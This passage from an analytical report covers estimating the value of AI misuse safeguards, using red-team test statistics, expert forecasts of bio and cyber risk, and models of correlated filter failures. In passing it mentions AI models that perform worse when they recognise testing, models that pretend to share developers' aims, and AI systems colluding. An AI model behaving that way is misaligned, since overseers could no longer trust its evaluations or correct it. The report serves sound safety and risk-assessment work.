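| 6 hours for every request | $40m | 80% |
| 6 weeks once, then nothing | $100m | 50% |
| 24 hours a request for half the attackers, nothing for the other half | $103m | 49% |

Twelve hours a request adds up to 6 weeks over the first 20 requests. A test that stopped there and recorded only the total time couldn't distinguish the first row from the third, although the third has five times the harm. Extending the curve beyond the test therefore requires a large assumption. The last row has the same average as the first, 12 hours a request, but almost all of its harm comes from people the filter doesn't slow at all. The analyst should calculate the harm for each tester's curve and average the results, instead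 of averaging the curves first.

The same equations can give a value for protections that don't slow attackers. Clymer and colleagues note that measures outside the company, such as stronger defences for critical infrastructure, would lower either the damage D or attackers' chances of success with and without AI. The emergency shutdown procedure from the earlier example halves D, so it would halve the harm in every row above.

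### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. Left as they stand, most of them could understate it:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Estimated harm with the safeguard would be |
|---|---|---|
| Only attempts of at least two weeks succeed | The model helps someone succeed within days | Too low |
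| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | Releasing the model attracts more attempts, or its safeguards deter some | Too low, or too high |
| Attempts are independent | People share what they learn about the safeguard | Too low |
| The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also makes a successful attack more damaging | Too low |
| People make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model | They choose requests that the safeguard handles badly, or stop using the model | Too low |
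| People make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | They need fewer, or gain from extra ones | Too low |

The expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses from each attempt, whether or not the attempts are independent. But shared knowledge raises each later attempt's chance of success, and testing by one person working alone wouldn't reveal that increase.

Equation 4 relies on the fifth assumption, that people keep using the model however much of their time the safeguards waste. A strong enough safeguard then pushes the protected success curve below the no-model curve, which makes U negative. Real attackers would abandon the model and work without it, so for each length of attempt the analyst should use the higher of the two chances of success.

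For the sixth assumption, the paper recommends an upper bound for Q, the number of requests a person makes, as the cautious choice. This is cautious only if the experts also raise p_pre(t). In equation 4, more requests mean more encounters with the safeguard, so raising Q alone makes the safeguard look better. If attackers in the example needed five requests a week instead of ten, the filter would waste half as much of their time and yearly harm would be $40m instead of $20m.

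Cautious assumptions in a safety argument can also distort a comparison of costs and benefits. Doubling the assumed number of attempts is cautious for a decision about whether to release the model, but it also doubles the filter's estimated saving, from $180m to $360m. Assuming that attackers need only half as long to get past the filter is cautious too, but it lowers the saving to $160m. To estimate a return on control, the analyst should give each input a range that reflects its actual uncertainty and draw from that range in the outer loop of the simulation.

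Clymer and colleagues describe their simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It works best for harms that take weeks of effort and many requests. They find this kind of safety argument hard to justify when a few answers are enough to cause great damage, or when the damage comes quickly. They also simulate the safeguards suddenly failing after release, which is a separate problem from estimating how well the safeguards work on the first day.

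### What a finite test can show

When a red team never gets past a safeguard, the company has to decide what failure rate to assume. If testers make 300 independent attempts and the true failure rate is p, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For n independent attempts with no successes, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

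A company can use a confidence level other than 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose the level for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. At 99% confidence, the bound from 300 trials without a failure is about 1.5%.

A bound is a single number, but the outer loop needs a whole distribution of failure rates. A common way to get one is to treat every failure rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before the test, then update on the results. After k failures in n trials, the result is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. For 300 trials with no failures, its average is 0.33%, and 95% of it lies below 1%. A spreadsheet can draw from this distribution with the formula 1 − u^(1/301), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Two failures in the 300 trials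 would raise the average to 1%.

All of this depends on the word "independent". Kaur argues that when an expert makes a hundred tries and adapts each one to the last, the whole campaign is one trial, and that counting the tries separately is the likeliest way to misuse these statistics. Similar requests cause a milder version of the problem. If requests come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the usual approximation is:

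**effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

The same 300 clean results can therefore support very different bounds:

| Make-up of the 300 clean results | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 independent attempts | 300 | 1% |
| 30 groups of 10 similar requests, correlation 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 12 groups of 25 similar requests, correlation 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 3 experts who each make 100 linked tries | 3 | 63% |

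Few companies could pay for 300 separate expert campaigns, so it makes sense to record how long each success took, as Clymer and colleagues do. These times contain more information than a count of successful and failed campaigns. If nobody succeeds in 200 hours, however, the company learns only that success takes longer than that.

A red team's failure to break a safeguard is also weak evidence that the safeguard is good if the team would have failed against a bad one too. Kaur proposes testing the same red team on a system with a known weakness. Suppose a team would break a bad safeguard 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If the company initially considers good and bad equally likely, one failed campaign cuts the probability that the safeguard is bad from 50% to 10%. If the team would instead break a good safeguard 85% of the time, the same failure cuts that probability only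 to 40%. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference systems but almost never report how the red team did against them.

Even when trials are independent, a test set can be too small to reveal rare failures. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of passing a 520-request test without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 requests, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. If the failure rate is around 1%, 299 requests are enough to reduce the chance to 5%, and seven of the eight sets are that large or nearly so. Kaur concludes that tests of this size are useful for common failures but far too small for rare catastrophic ones, which seems right.

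More trials of the same kind don't reduce the uncertainty about attacks unlike those in the test. The 1% bound holds only for attempts like the ones tested, and without an assumption about how real attempts relate to those, a clean test sets no limit on the failure rate in use. The analyst has to estimate the effect of this difference. If 9% of real attempts resemble nothing in the test and the worked company's filter stops none of them, its estimated overall failure rate is 9% plus 0.33% of the other 91%, or 9.3%. Running 3,000 clean trials instead of 300 would lower that estimate only to 9.0%.

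If the filter fails 1% of the time, it leaves $2m of expected yearly loss from severe events, so the monitor (safeguard B) couldn't repay its $3m cost even if it caught every event the filter missed. If the filter fails 9.3% of the time, it leaves $18.6m, and B saves a quarter of that, about $4.7m. The 9% is a judgement, since no test produced it.

### What developers publish

Developers' published results seldom contain enough detail for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. The one example Kaur works through, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, reports four flagged requests out of 328, which implies a failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per request. However, Anthropic sampled five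 answers to each request, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. A company would want the failure rate per answer, because answers are what users receive.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds similar problems in results at or near zero. One OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result counts tasks, each tried up to 30 times, so neither count can be used as a number of independent trials. A "0%" reported without a number of trials is even less useful, because it may be rounded and gives no n for the formula.

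Some system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, report how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. This measure is closer to harm than a block rate and could inform p_pre(t). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collected such figures for biology and describes them as estimates from small samples without confidence intervals, so an apparent change from one model to the next may be noise. It adds that a model may perform worse when it recognises that it is being tested, which would make the unprotected model look less dangerous and the safeguards less valuable.

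The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun turning safeguard tests into estimates of remaining risk. They combine data on how much effort getting past the safeguards takes with experts' estimates of how many attackers there are and how much time they would spend. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates total risk for nine kinds of cyber attack, but it also relies on expert judgement and warns against treating its results as forecasts.

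## Asking experts how much AI safeguards would reduce harm

Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate the inputs that a red team can't measure, such as the number of attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does the same, because little data directly links real harm to the use of AI. Like the nuclear power industry, it uses expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting people's judgements as numbers.

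### What to ask and how to combine the answers

Some surveys of experts don't produce estimates that a simulation can use. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce various risks. 84% agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would effectively reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But an expert who thinks a filter prevents 20% of the harm and one who thinks it prevents 95% could both agree. In the worked example, the monitor (safeguard B) repays its cost only if it prevents at least 15% of the severe events that the filter misses, and the percentage of experts who agree that a measure is effective can't show whether it does.

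A more useful approach is to ask experts for a quantity under stated conditions. The expert estimates the probability of an event in a certain year without the safeguard, then with it. The difference is the safeguard's estimated effect, as long as the expert imagines two worlds that are otherwise the same. This can be hard, because someone asked to imagine a world with strict new safeguards may assume that a disaster prompted them and raise the risk estimate for that reason.

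Experts also need to say how unsure they are. The *Methodology* asks for a most likely value and a confidence interval, and an analyst then fits a probability distribution to the answers. The outer loop of the simulation can draw from that distribution.

Splitting a hard question into easier ones often helps. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates yearly deaths from epidemics that lone attackers start on purpose. The model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, how often something would stop them, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Righetti puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%, and estimates that it would rise to 1.0% (90% range: 0.15% to 13%) if AI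 could coach science graduates through both the laboratory work and the planning.

Estimating the inputs separately also shows how much the effect of one depends on another. If 10% of science graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths in the model would stay below 10,000 a year. If instead only the share who would try changed, to one graduate in a million, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A safeguard that reduces either input by a given percentage therefore prevents many more deaths when the other input is high.

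Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed Righetti's estimates. Their median answers were 0.1% without the AI coaching and 0.6% with it. They first read a draft of the reasoning, which Righetti acknowledges may have anchored them, so their agreement is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be.

The Delphi method is designed to keep the benefit of discussion while limiting this kind of influence. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three rounds and argues that this process removes disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions and leaves the real ones visible. Experts may still move toward the group's answer without learning anything, and the narrower range of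 estimates would then make the simulation understate the uncertainty.

Finally, the analyst has to combine the answers. Suppose five experts think that B would prevent 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 70% of the remaining severe events:

| Pooled answer | Effectiveness | Yearly saving | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | $2m | −33% |
| Mean | 25% | $5m | 67% |

B is worth buying if the company uses the mean of the experts' estimates, but not if it uses the median. If the company trusts all five experts equally, the mean is the right choice for calculating expected loss, because the saving is proportional to B's effectiveness. But without the one expert who said 70%, the mean falls to about 14% and B no longer repays its cost.

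A better approach is to keep all the answers. In each round of the outer loop, the computer picks an expert at random and uses a value from that expert's range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* pools its experts in a similar way. For B, this gives the same average return of 67%, and it also shows a 60% chance that B won't repay its cost, because three of the five experts put its effectiveness below 15%.

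### Epidemic risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) comes close to the comparison that return on control requires. The institute asked experts and forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute calls this the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

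The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Situation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard would require developers of the most advanced AI models to keep the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and to protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Under the other, major economies would legally require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

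AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk. The safeguards remove 0.85 points, which is about 89% of the added risk and 68% of the total risk of 1.25%. The 0.85 points matter more than either percentage for calculating a return on control. If such an epidemic cost $1tn, a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic, the safeguards would save $8.5bn a year.

The 89% is only illustrative, however, because it combines three medians that may come from three different people. Here are three imaginary experts whose answers have the same medians as the real panel's:

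| | No added assumption | With AI | With AI and safeguards | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.05% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 71% |
| Expert 2 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 75% |
| Expert 3 | 1% | 5% | 3% | 50% |
| **Median of each column** | **0.3%** | **1.25%** | **0.4%** | **71%** |

Dividing the medians still gives 89%, although none of the three experts thinks the safeguards remove more than 75%. Their average reduction is 1 percentage point rather than 0.85, mostly because of Expert 3. An analyst should calculate each expert's reduction before pooling the results.

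Even if the 89% average is correct, it could overstate how much of the risk from AI the safeguards removed, because DNA screening would also stop some people who don't use AI. If screening cut the original 0.3% risk to 0.15%, AI would add 0.25 points of risk with the safeguards in place (0.4 minus 0.15), and the safeguards would have removed 74% of AI's contribution. The total risk reduction would still be 0.85 points.

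The 0.4% is for both safeguards together, so it doesn't give the value of either. If each multiplied the risk by the same fraction, either one alone would reduce it from 1.25% to about 0.71%, a fall of 0.54 points. Together they would remove 0.85 points, less than twice that, because the second would have less risk left to remove. Alternatively, each might make the other more effective. Righetti lists getting around DNA screening as something a future AI might help with, and a well-protected model would refuse. A company can't tell from the combined figure which of these is right. It also couldn't put all the measures in place itself, since two of them are laws.

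The estimate assumes that AI has already given half of non-experts this ability. To get the expected reduction, the company has to multiply the 0.85 points by the probability of that situation, then add whatever the safeguards would contribute in other situations. If it put the probability at 10%, the product would be 0.085 points.

Most of the panel underestimated how soon AI would reach a related milestone. The median expert expected the epidemic risk to rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't do so until after 2030. The institute surveyed them between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists.

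### How the forecasts compared with a laboratory trial

Forecasts about the steps toward an attack are easier to check than a forecast of 0.3% a year, which nobody can check against a few years of history. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

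| | Complete all three tasks with internet only | With internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups expected the language models to help, but the trial found no statistically significant difference.

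If the two groups were about equal in size, the actual percentages correspond to five successes without language models and four with them. These counts are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but they are strong evidence against the forecasts. If the true success rate were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes out of 77 would be roughly one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would still be less than 1%.

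The ranking of the forecasters is less certain. None of the direct comparisons between groups that Parry and colleagues report was statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of their resampling checks. They draw no firm conclusion about whether forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge, so a company could reasonably include both kinds of people on its panel.

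If experts overestimate how much AI helps attackers, the company will overestimate the value of its safeguards. In the worked example, the filter prevents $180m of harm a year. If the experts' estimates of attackers' chances with an unprotected model were double the true values, the filter would prevent only $90m. But the company shouldn't halve every expert estimate, because forecasters have erred in both directions. They expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did, then overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models.

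Learning the result changed opinions about epidemics only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker has to do much more than complete the laboratory work. An analyst who assumed the two rise in proportion would overstate both the risk from AI and the benefit of a safeguard.

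In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, after people had seen the trial result and one another's forecasts. Some of the narrowing may reflect the new evidence and some may be conformity, but the survey can't separate the two. The forecasters who had predicted the trial best gave similar estimates to the rest. Their median estimate of epidemic risk was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it.

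The starting figure of 0.3% matches the earlier panel's unconditional estimate, even though AI had since met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members and the second survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1tn of damage. But it suggests that experts may not accurately predict what they would believe if a condition were met. This is a serious problem for estimates of safeguards, which rely on conditional forecasts. Neither the trial nor the second survey tested a forecast of how much a safeguard reduces harm.

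### Nine models of cyber attack

Cyber attacks are common enough that experts have some data to start from. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published the method described above together with nine models of cyber attack, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model multiplies four factors:

**yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

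SaferAI first used records of past attacks and expert review to estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. It then asked how the factors would change if AI could solve increasingly difficult tasks from two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for only one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

To broaden its study, SaferAI used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked their estimates for implausible values. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were close to the human panel's, but their estimates of how much AI would increase the other factors were often much lower. They therefore predicted less total harm, and the gap grew as the test tasks became harder. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI. A company that used those ranges in its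 outer loop would appear more certain about a safeguard's value than human experts are. Adding more simulated experts might not help, because language models trained on similar text are likely to make the same mistakes.

The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Only the chance of success has a fixed upper limit, 100%. Disagreements about the other three factors also multiply, so if the highest estimate of each is three times the lowest, estimates of the total harm can vary by a factor of 27. A safeguard that prevents a quarter of the harm might then save anything from $1m to $27m a year.

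SaferAI runs the models for three situations: little or no AI, the best AI available at the time, and AI that reliably solves every task in the two tests. In seven of the nine models, the best available AI increased the expected harm. None of the three situations adds a safeguard, so comparing them shows how much harm AI adds but doesn't measure the effect of a safeguard. Where AI adds little harm, safeguards on the AI model can't reduce harm by much.

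An analyst could add a fourth run with a safeguard in place. For example, banning accounts might reduce the number of attempts, while fixing software flaws faster would reduce the chance of success. This would measure how much the safeguard reduces risk, which SaferAI finds missing from companies' capability thresholds. However, SaferAI recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions for now.

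Rough estimates may still be good enough to rank safeguards that protect against the same kind of attack. If the estimated number of attackers is three times too high, the estimated savings from both safeguards will usually be three times too high, and their order won't change. But the overestimate could lead the company to buy a safeguard that isn't worth its cost.

### Why a severity score can't produce a loss curve

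Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about the harm that 24 kinds of AI risk could cause between late 2025 and late 2030. The experts considered one scenario in which organisations and governments add no further protections against AI risks, and another in which they adopt what the survey calls pragmatic mitigations. The experts judged harm to be less severe with the mitigations, and the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five.

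The survey reports average severity on a scale from 1, negligible, to 5, catastrophic. As with a risk matrix, a given change in the score can correspond to very different amounts of money. The top three levels cover these financial losses:

| Level | Financial loss | Value used in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | $1m to $100m | $10m |
| Severe | $100m to $10bn | $1bn |
| Catastrophic | Over $100bn | $100bn |

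Safeguards that lower the average score by the same amount can save very different amounts of money. If every outcome would otherwise be severe, turning half of them into substantial ones would lower the average score by half a point and save about $0.5bn on average. If every outcome would otherwise be catastrophic, turning half of them into severe ones would also lower the score by half a point, but would save about $50bn.

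A loss exceedance curve needs the probability of each size of loss, which an average score doesn't contain. The scale also combines financial losses with deaths, damage to democracy and other harms, so two experts who both answer "catastrophic" may have different events in mind. The scale puts inescapable authoritarian rule at the same level as one million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues, whose scale it is, note that it might belong with more than 100 million.

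The probabilities behind the scores are more useful. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts gave an average 21.5% chance of catastrophe over the five years if nobody adds protections, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 4.7% a year. The data are public, so an analyst could compare such probabilities with and without the mitigations. But adding them up across the 24 risks would count some events twice, because AI help with a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues also describe the figures as summaries of expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The survey combines the mitigations into a single scenario, so its results can't show how much any one of them contributes.

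## Safeguards that fail together

Most companies add a second safeguard in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. The company in the worked example is considering safeguard C, a second filter that costs $8m a year. When the company tests safeguard C alone, it stops 90% of severe events, the same share as the filter the company already runs.

The usual way to value C is to multiply the failure rates. With the existing filter, the company expects to lose $20m a year to severe events, down from $200m with no filter. If C misses a tenth of what remains, the loss falls to $2m. C then saves $18m a year, and its return is (18 ÷ 8) − 1, or 125%.

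But nobody has tested C on the attempts that the existing filter misses. C missed a tenth of all the attempts in its own test, whereas in use it matters only for those that have already got past a similar filter, and these may be unusually hard to catch. Multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the failures are independent, as it did for Arora and colleagues' three security measures. To repay its $8m, C has to stop 40% of the severe events that the existing filter misses, and its test score of 90% doesn't show whether it will.

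### The beta factor

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once, such as a flood that disables a pump and its backup. The company's filters could fail together in several ways. One trick of wording might get past both, or an employee might switch both off after customers complain about false alarms.

The beta factor, b, is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause it shares with another safeguard. Let q be the failure rate of each filter, here 10%. The shared cause defeats both filters with probability bq. Each filter also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − b)q, and because those reasons are independent, they defeat both filters at once with probability ((1 − b)q)². Adding the two gives:

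**joint failure = bq + ((1 − b)q)²**

(The sum ignores the small chance that shared and separate causes coincide. In this example, the correction never reaches $0.1m.)

| b | Both filters fail | Remaining severe loss | C saves | Return on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $2m | $18m | 125% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | $3.6m | $16.4m | 105% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | $10.5m | $9.5m | 19% |
| 1 | 10% | $20m | $0 | −100% |

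C is worth its cost only while b is below about 0.58. A company could therefore be quite wrong about b and still be right to buy C, as long as a good share of the filters' failures aren't common to both.

Shared causes matter more as safeguards improve. With b at 0.1 and filters that each fail 10% of the time, the shared cause makes joint failure 1.8 times as likely as it would be if the filters failed independently. If each filter fails only 1% of the time, joint failure is 11 times as likely as it would be with independent filters.

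Correlated failures also limit what a company can gain by adding safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time. If just a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause common to all ten, they would fail together 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as if the failures were independent.

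### Uncertainty that both filters share

Two filters can also fail together because the company is wrong about both for the same reason. Suppose it tested them against the attacks its staff knew about. In a favourable world, which the company considers 90% likely, real attackers use much the same methods and each filter fails 1% of the time. In an unfavourable world, attackers have found a method the staff haven't thought of, and each filter fails 91% of the time.

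Each filter still fails 10% of the time on average (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%). Within either world the failures are independent, so the probability that both filters fail is 0.01² in the favourable world and 0.91² in the unfavourable one. The weighted average is 8.3% (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.8281). C now saves only $3.4m, a return of −57%.

The general rule takes two lines to derive. Let p be the failure rate in whichever world turns out to be real, and let E[ ] mean the average over worlds. The joint failure rate in a given world is p², so the company should expect E[p²]. The variance of p is by definition E[(p − E[p])²], which multiplies out to E[p²] − E[p]². Rearranging gives:

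**E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)**

Multiplying the average failure rates gives E[p]², or 1%, but leaves out the variance, which is 7.3% here. When the two safeguards have different failure rates, covariance replaces the variance. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses the covariance version for an AI model that writes software and another that checks it for flaws. Ghanem traces the idea to Eckhardt and Lee, who pointed out that some problems are hard for everyone.

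The company can reach the same result by working out how likely the unfavourable world is once the existing filter has failed. The filter fails 10% of the time overall, and 9.1 of those 10 percentage points come from the unfavourable world, so after a failure the unfavourable world is 91% likely. C then misses the attempt with probability 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.01, or 83%. It therefore stops 17% of what gets past the existing filter, well short of the 40% it needs.

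Splitting the figures by world shows where C's value comes from:

| | Severe loss with existing filter | With both filters | C saves | Return on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable world | $2m | $0.02m | $1.98m | −75% |
| Unfavourable world | $182m | $165.6m | $16.4m | 105% |
| Average | $20m | $16.6m | $3.4m | −57% |

The 125% return does not occur in either world. In the favourable one, the existing filter works so well that C can prevent almost no further loss. In the unfavourable one, C is a poor filter, but it still pays for itself because the loss is so large that preventing 9% of it saves a lot of money.

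In the earlier example, 9% of real attempts resemble nothing in the company's tests. If the company tested C and the existing filter with the same requests, C may well miss the same 9% that the filter misses. The share of attempts that get through would then fall only from 9.3% to 9.0%, and C, which costs $8m, would save $0.6m a year.

### Putting dependence into the simulation

An analyst who can name a shared cause should simulate it directly. In a spreadsheet, the cause gets its own column of random numbers. With b at 0.5, the shared cause occurs in 5% of attempts and defeats both filters, and two further columns give each filter its own 5% chance of failing. The filters need separate columns here. Reusing one column for both would make them fail together every time, which is the case of b = 1. (Using the same draws in the runs with and without C is a different matter, and still a good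 idea.)

Shared uncertainty belongs in the outer loop of the two-level simulation. In each round, the computer draws one world, and both filters take their failure rates from it. It's easy to draw the rates separately by mistake, because each filter comes with its own test report and range. In the example, separate draws would bring the joint failure rate back down to 1% and C's return back up to 125%.

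Sometimes the analyst believes that two quantities rise and fall together but can't say why. A copula handles this case. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends copulas for simulating AI failures that spread through a chain of tasks, such as forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The method relies on Sklar's theorem, which for two quantities states that:

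**H(x, y) = K(F(x), G(y))**

H(x, y) is the probability that the first quantity is at most x and the second is at most y. F(x) and G(y) are the separate probabilities of those two events, and K is the copula, the function that combines F and G into H. The analyst can therefore choose a range for each filter from that filter's own tests, and choose the dependence between the filters separately.

The Gaussian copula is the most familiar kind. The computer draws two numbers with a chosen correlation from bell curves, converts each into a percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile of the corresponding filter's range. To simulate failures directly, it can count a filter as failing whenever its percentile is below 10. At a correlation of 0.5, both filters fail in 3.2% of draws and C returns 69%. At 0.8, both fail in 5.6% of draws and C returns 9%. A correlation of 0.8 is not equivalent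 to a beta factor b of 0.8, which would give a joint failure rate of 8% and a return of about −50%.

When two filters can each only fail or not fail, a copula determines only how often they fail together, but when losses vary in size, its shape matters too. A Gaussian copula makes extreme values of two quantities nearly unrelated, even when the quantities are strongly correlated in ordinary years, while a t-copula makes extremes tend to occur together. Two analysts using different copulas could agree on the range of every quantity and on the correlation, and still get very different losses in the worst years.

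AI has too little history to settle that choice. Perrier suggests borrowing distributions from comparable technologies until AI data accumulate. This seems reasonable for estimating how often one component fails, but riskier for estimating how often components fail together, because two AI filters may have learned from much of the same text, a link that doesn't exist between two warehouse robots' motors. Where the analyst can name a cause of joint failure, simulating it is usually better than picking a correlation, because staff can judge how likely it is that one trick of wording beats both filters, while few people have a view on whether a correlation is 0.5 or 0.8.

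### How much AI safeguards overlap

Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven conditions that could make them fail. The techniques are ways of training, designing or adjusting a model, not filters that run beside it. They include training on feedback from people or from another AI, and "weak-to-strong" training, in which a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model.

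| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost | 2 | 1 |
| AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| The AI pretends early in training to share its developers' aims | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely | 4 | 0 |
| Checking an answer is no easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
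| Good behaviour in training turns dangerous elsewhere | 6 | 0 |

Five of the seven conditions could make training on human feedback fail. The same five, plus collusion, could make AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail. On this analysis, adding either of these to human feedback protects against no additional condition. All three fit easily into the way companies already train models, which seems to be why they are both cheap and similar.

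Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Debate could expose a model that is only pretending, which representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering still works under most of the conditions that make debate fail. Neither addresses behaviour that is good in training but becomes dangerous outside it.

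These are judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory. Their text and summary table are also inconsistent in places. For a technique called iterated amplification, the text lists deception and collusion as dangers, but the table marks it as free of both. The comparison also doesn't provide a beta factor, because it doesn't estimate how likely each condition is. Two techniques could share five conditions that almost never occur and differ on the only one that is likely to occur.

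Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, though in answering test questions rather than in working as safeguards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests and found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Ghanem describes a similar finding by Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a measure that corrects for chance agreement. A company that chooses both of its filters by their test scores may therefore get two that tend to fail together.

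The simulation requires how often two filters are wrong on the same attempt, rather than how often they agree when both are wrong. A filter can only block or allow, so two filters that both miss an attack always agree. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often errors coincide. It marked AI forecasters right or wrong on 50 questions and found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model. By the formula given earlier for groups of similar test requests, ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

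If two filters each fail at rate q and their failures have a correlation of r, they fail together at a rate of q² + r × q × (1 − q). If the company built both filters on one model and their failures had the same correlation of 0.68, they would fail together 7.1% of the time and C would return −28%. C breaks even at a correlation of about 0.56. These agents were wrong far more often than the filters are, and on questions with no attacker involved, so their correlation is only a rough guide to the filters' correlation.

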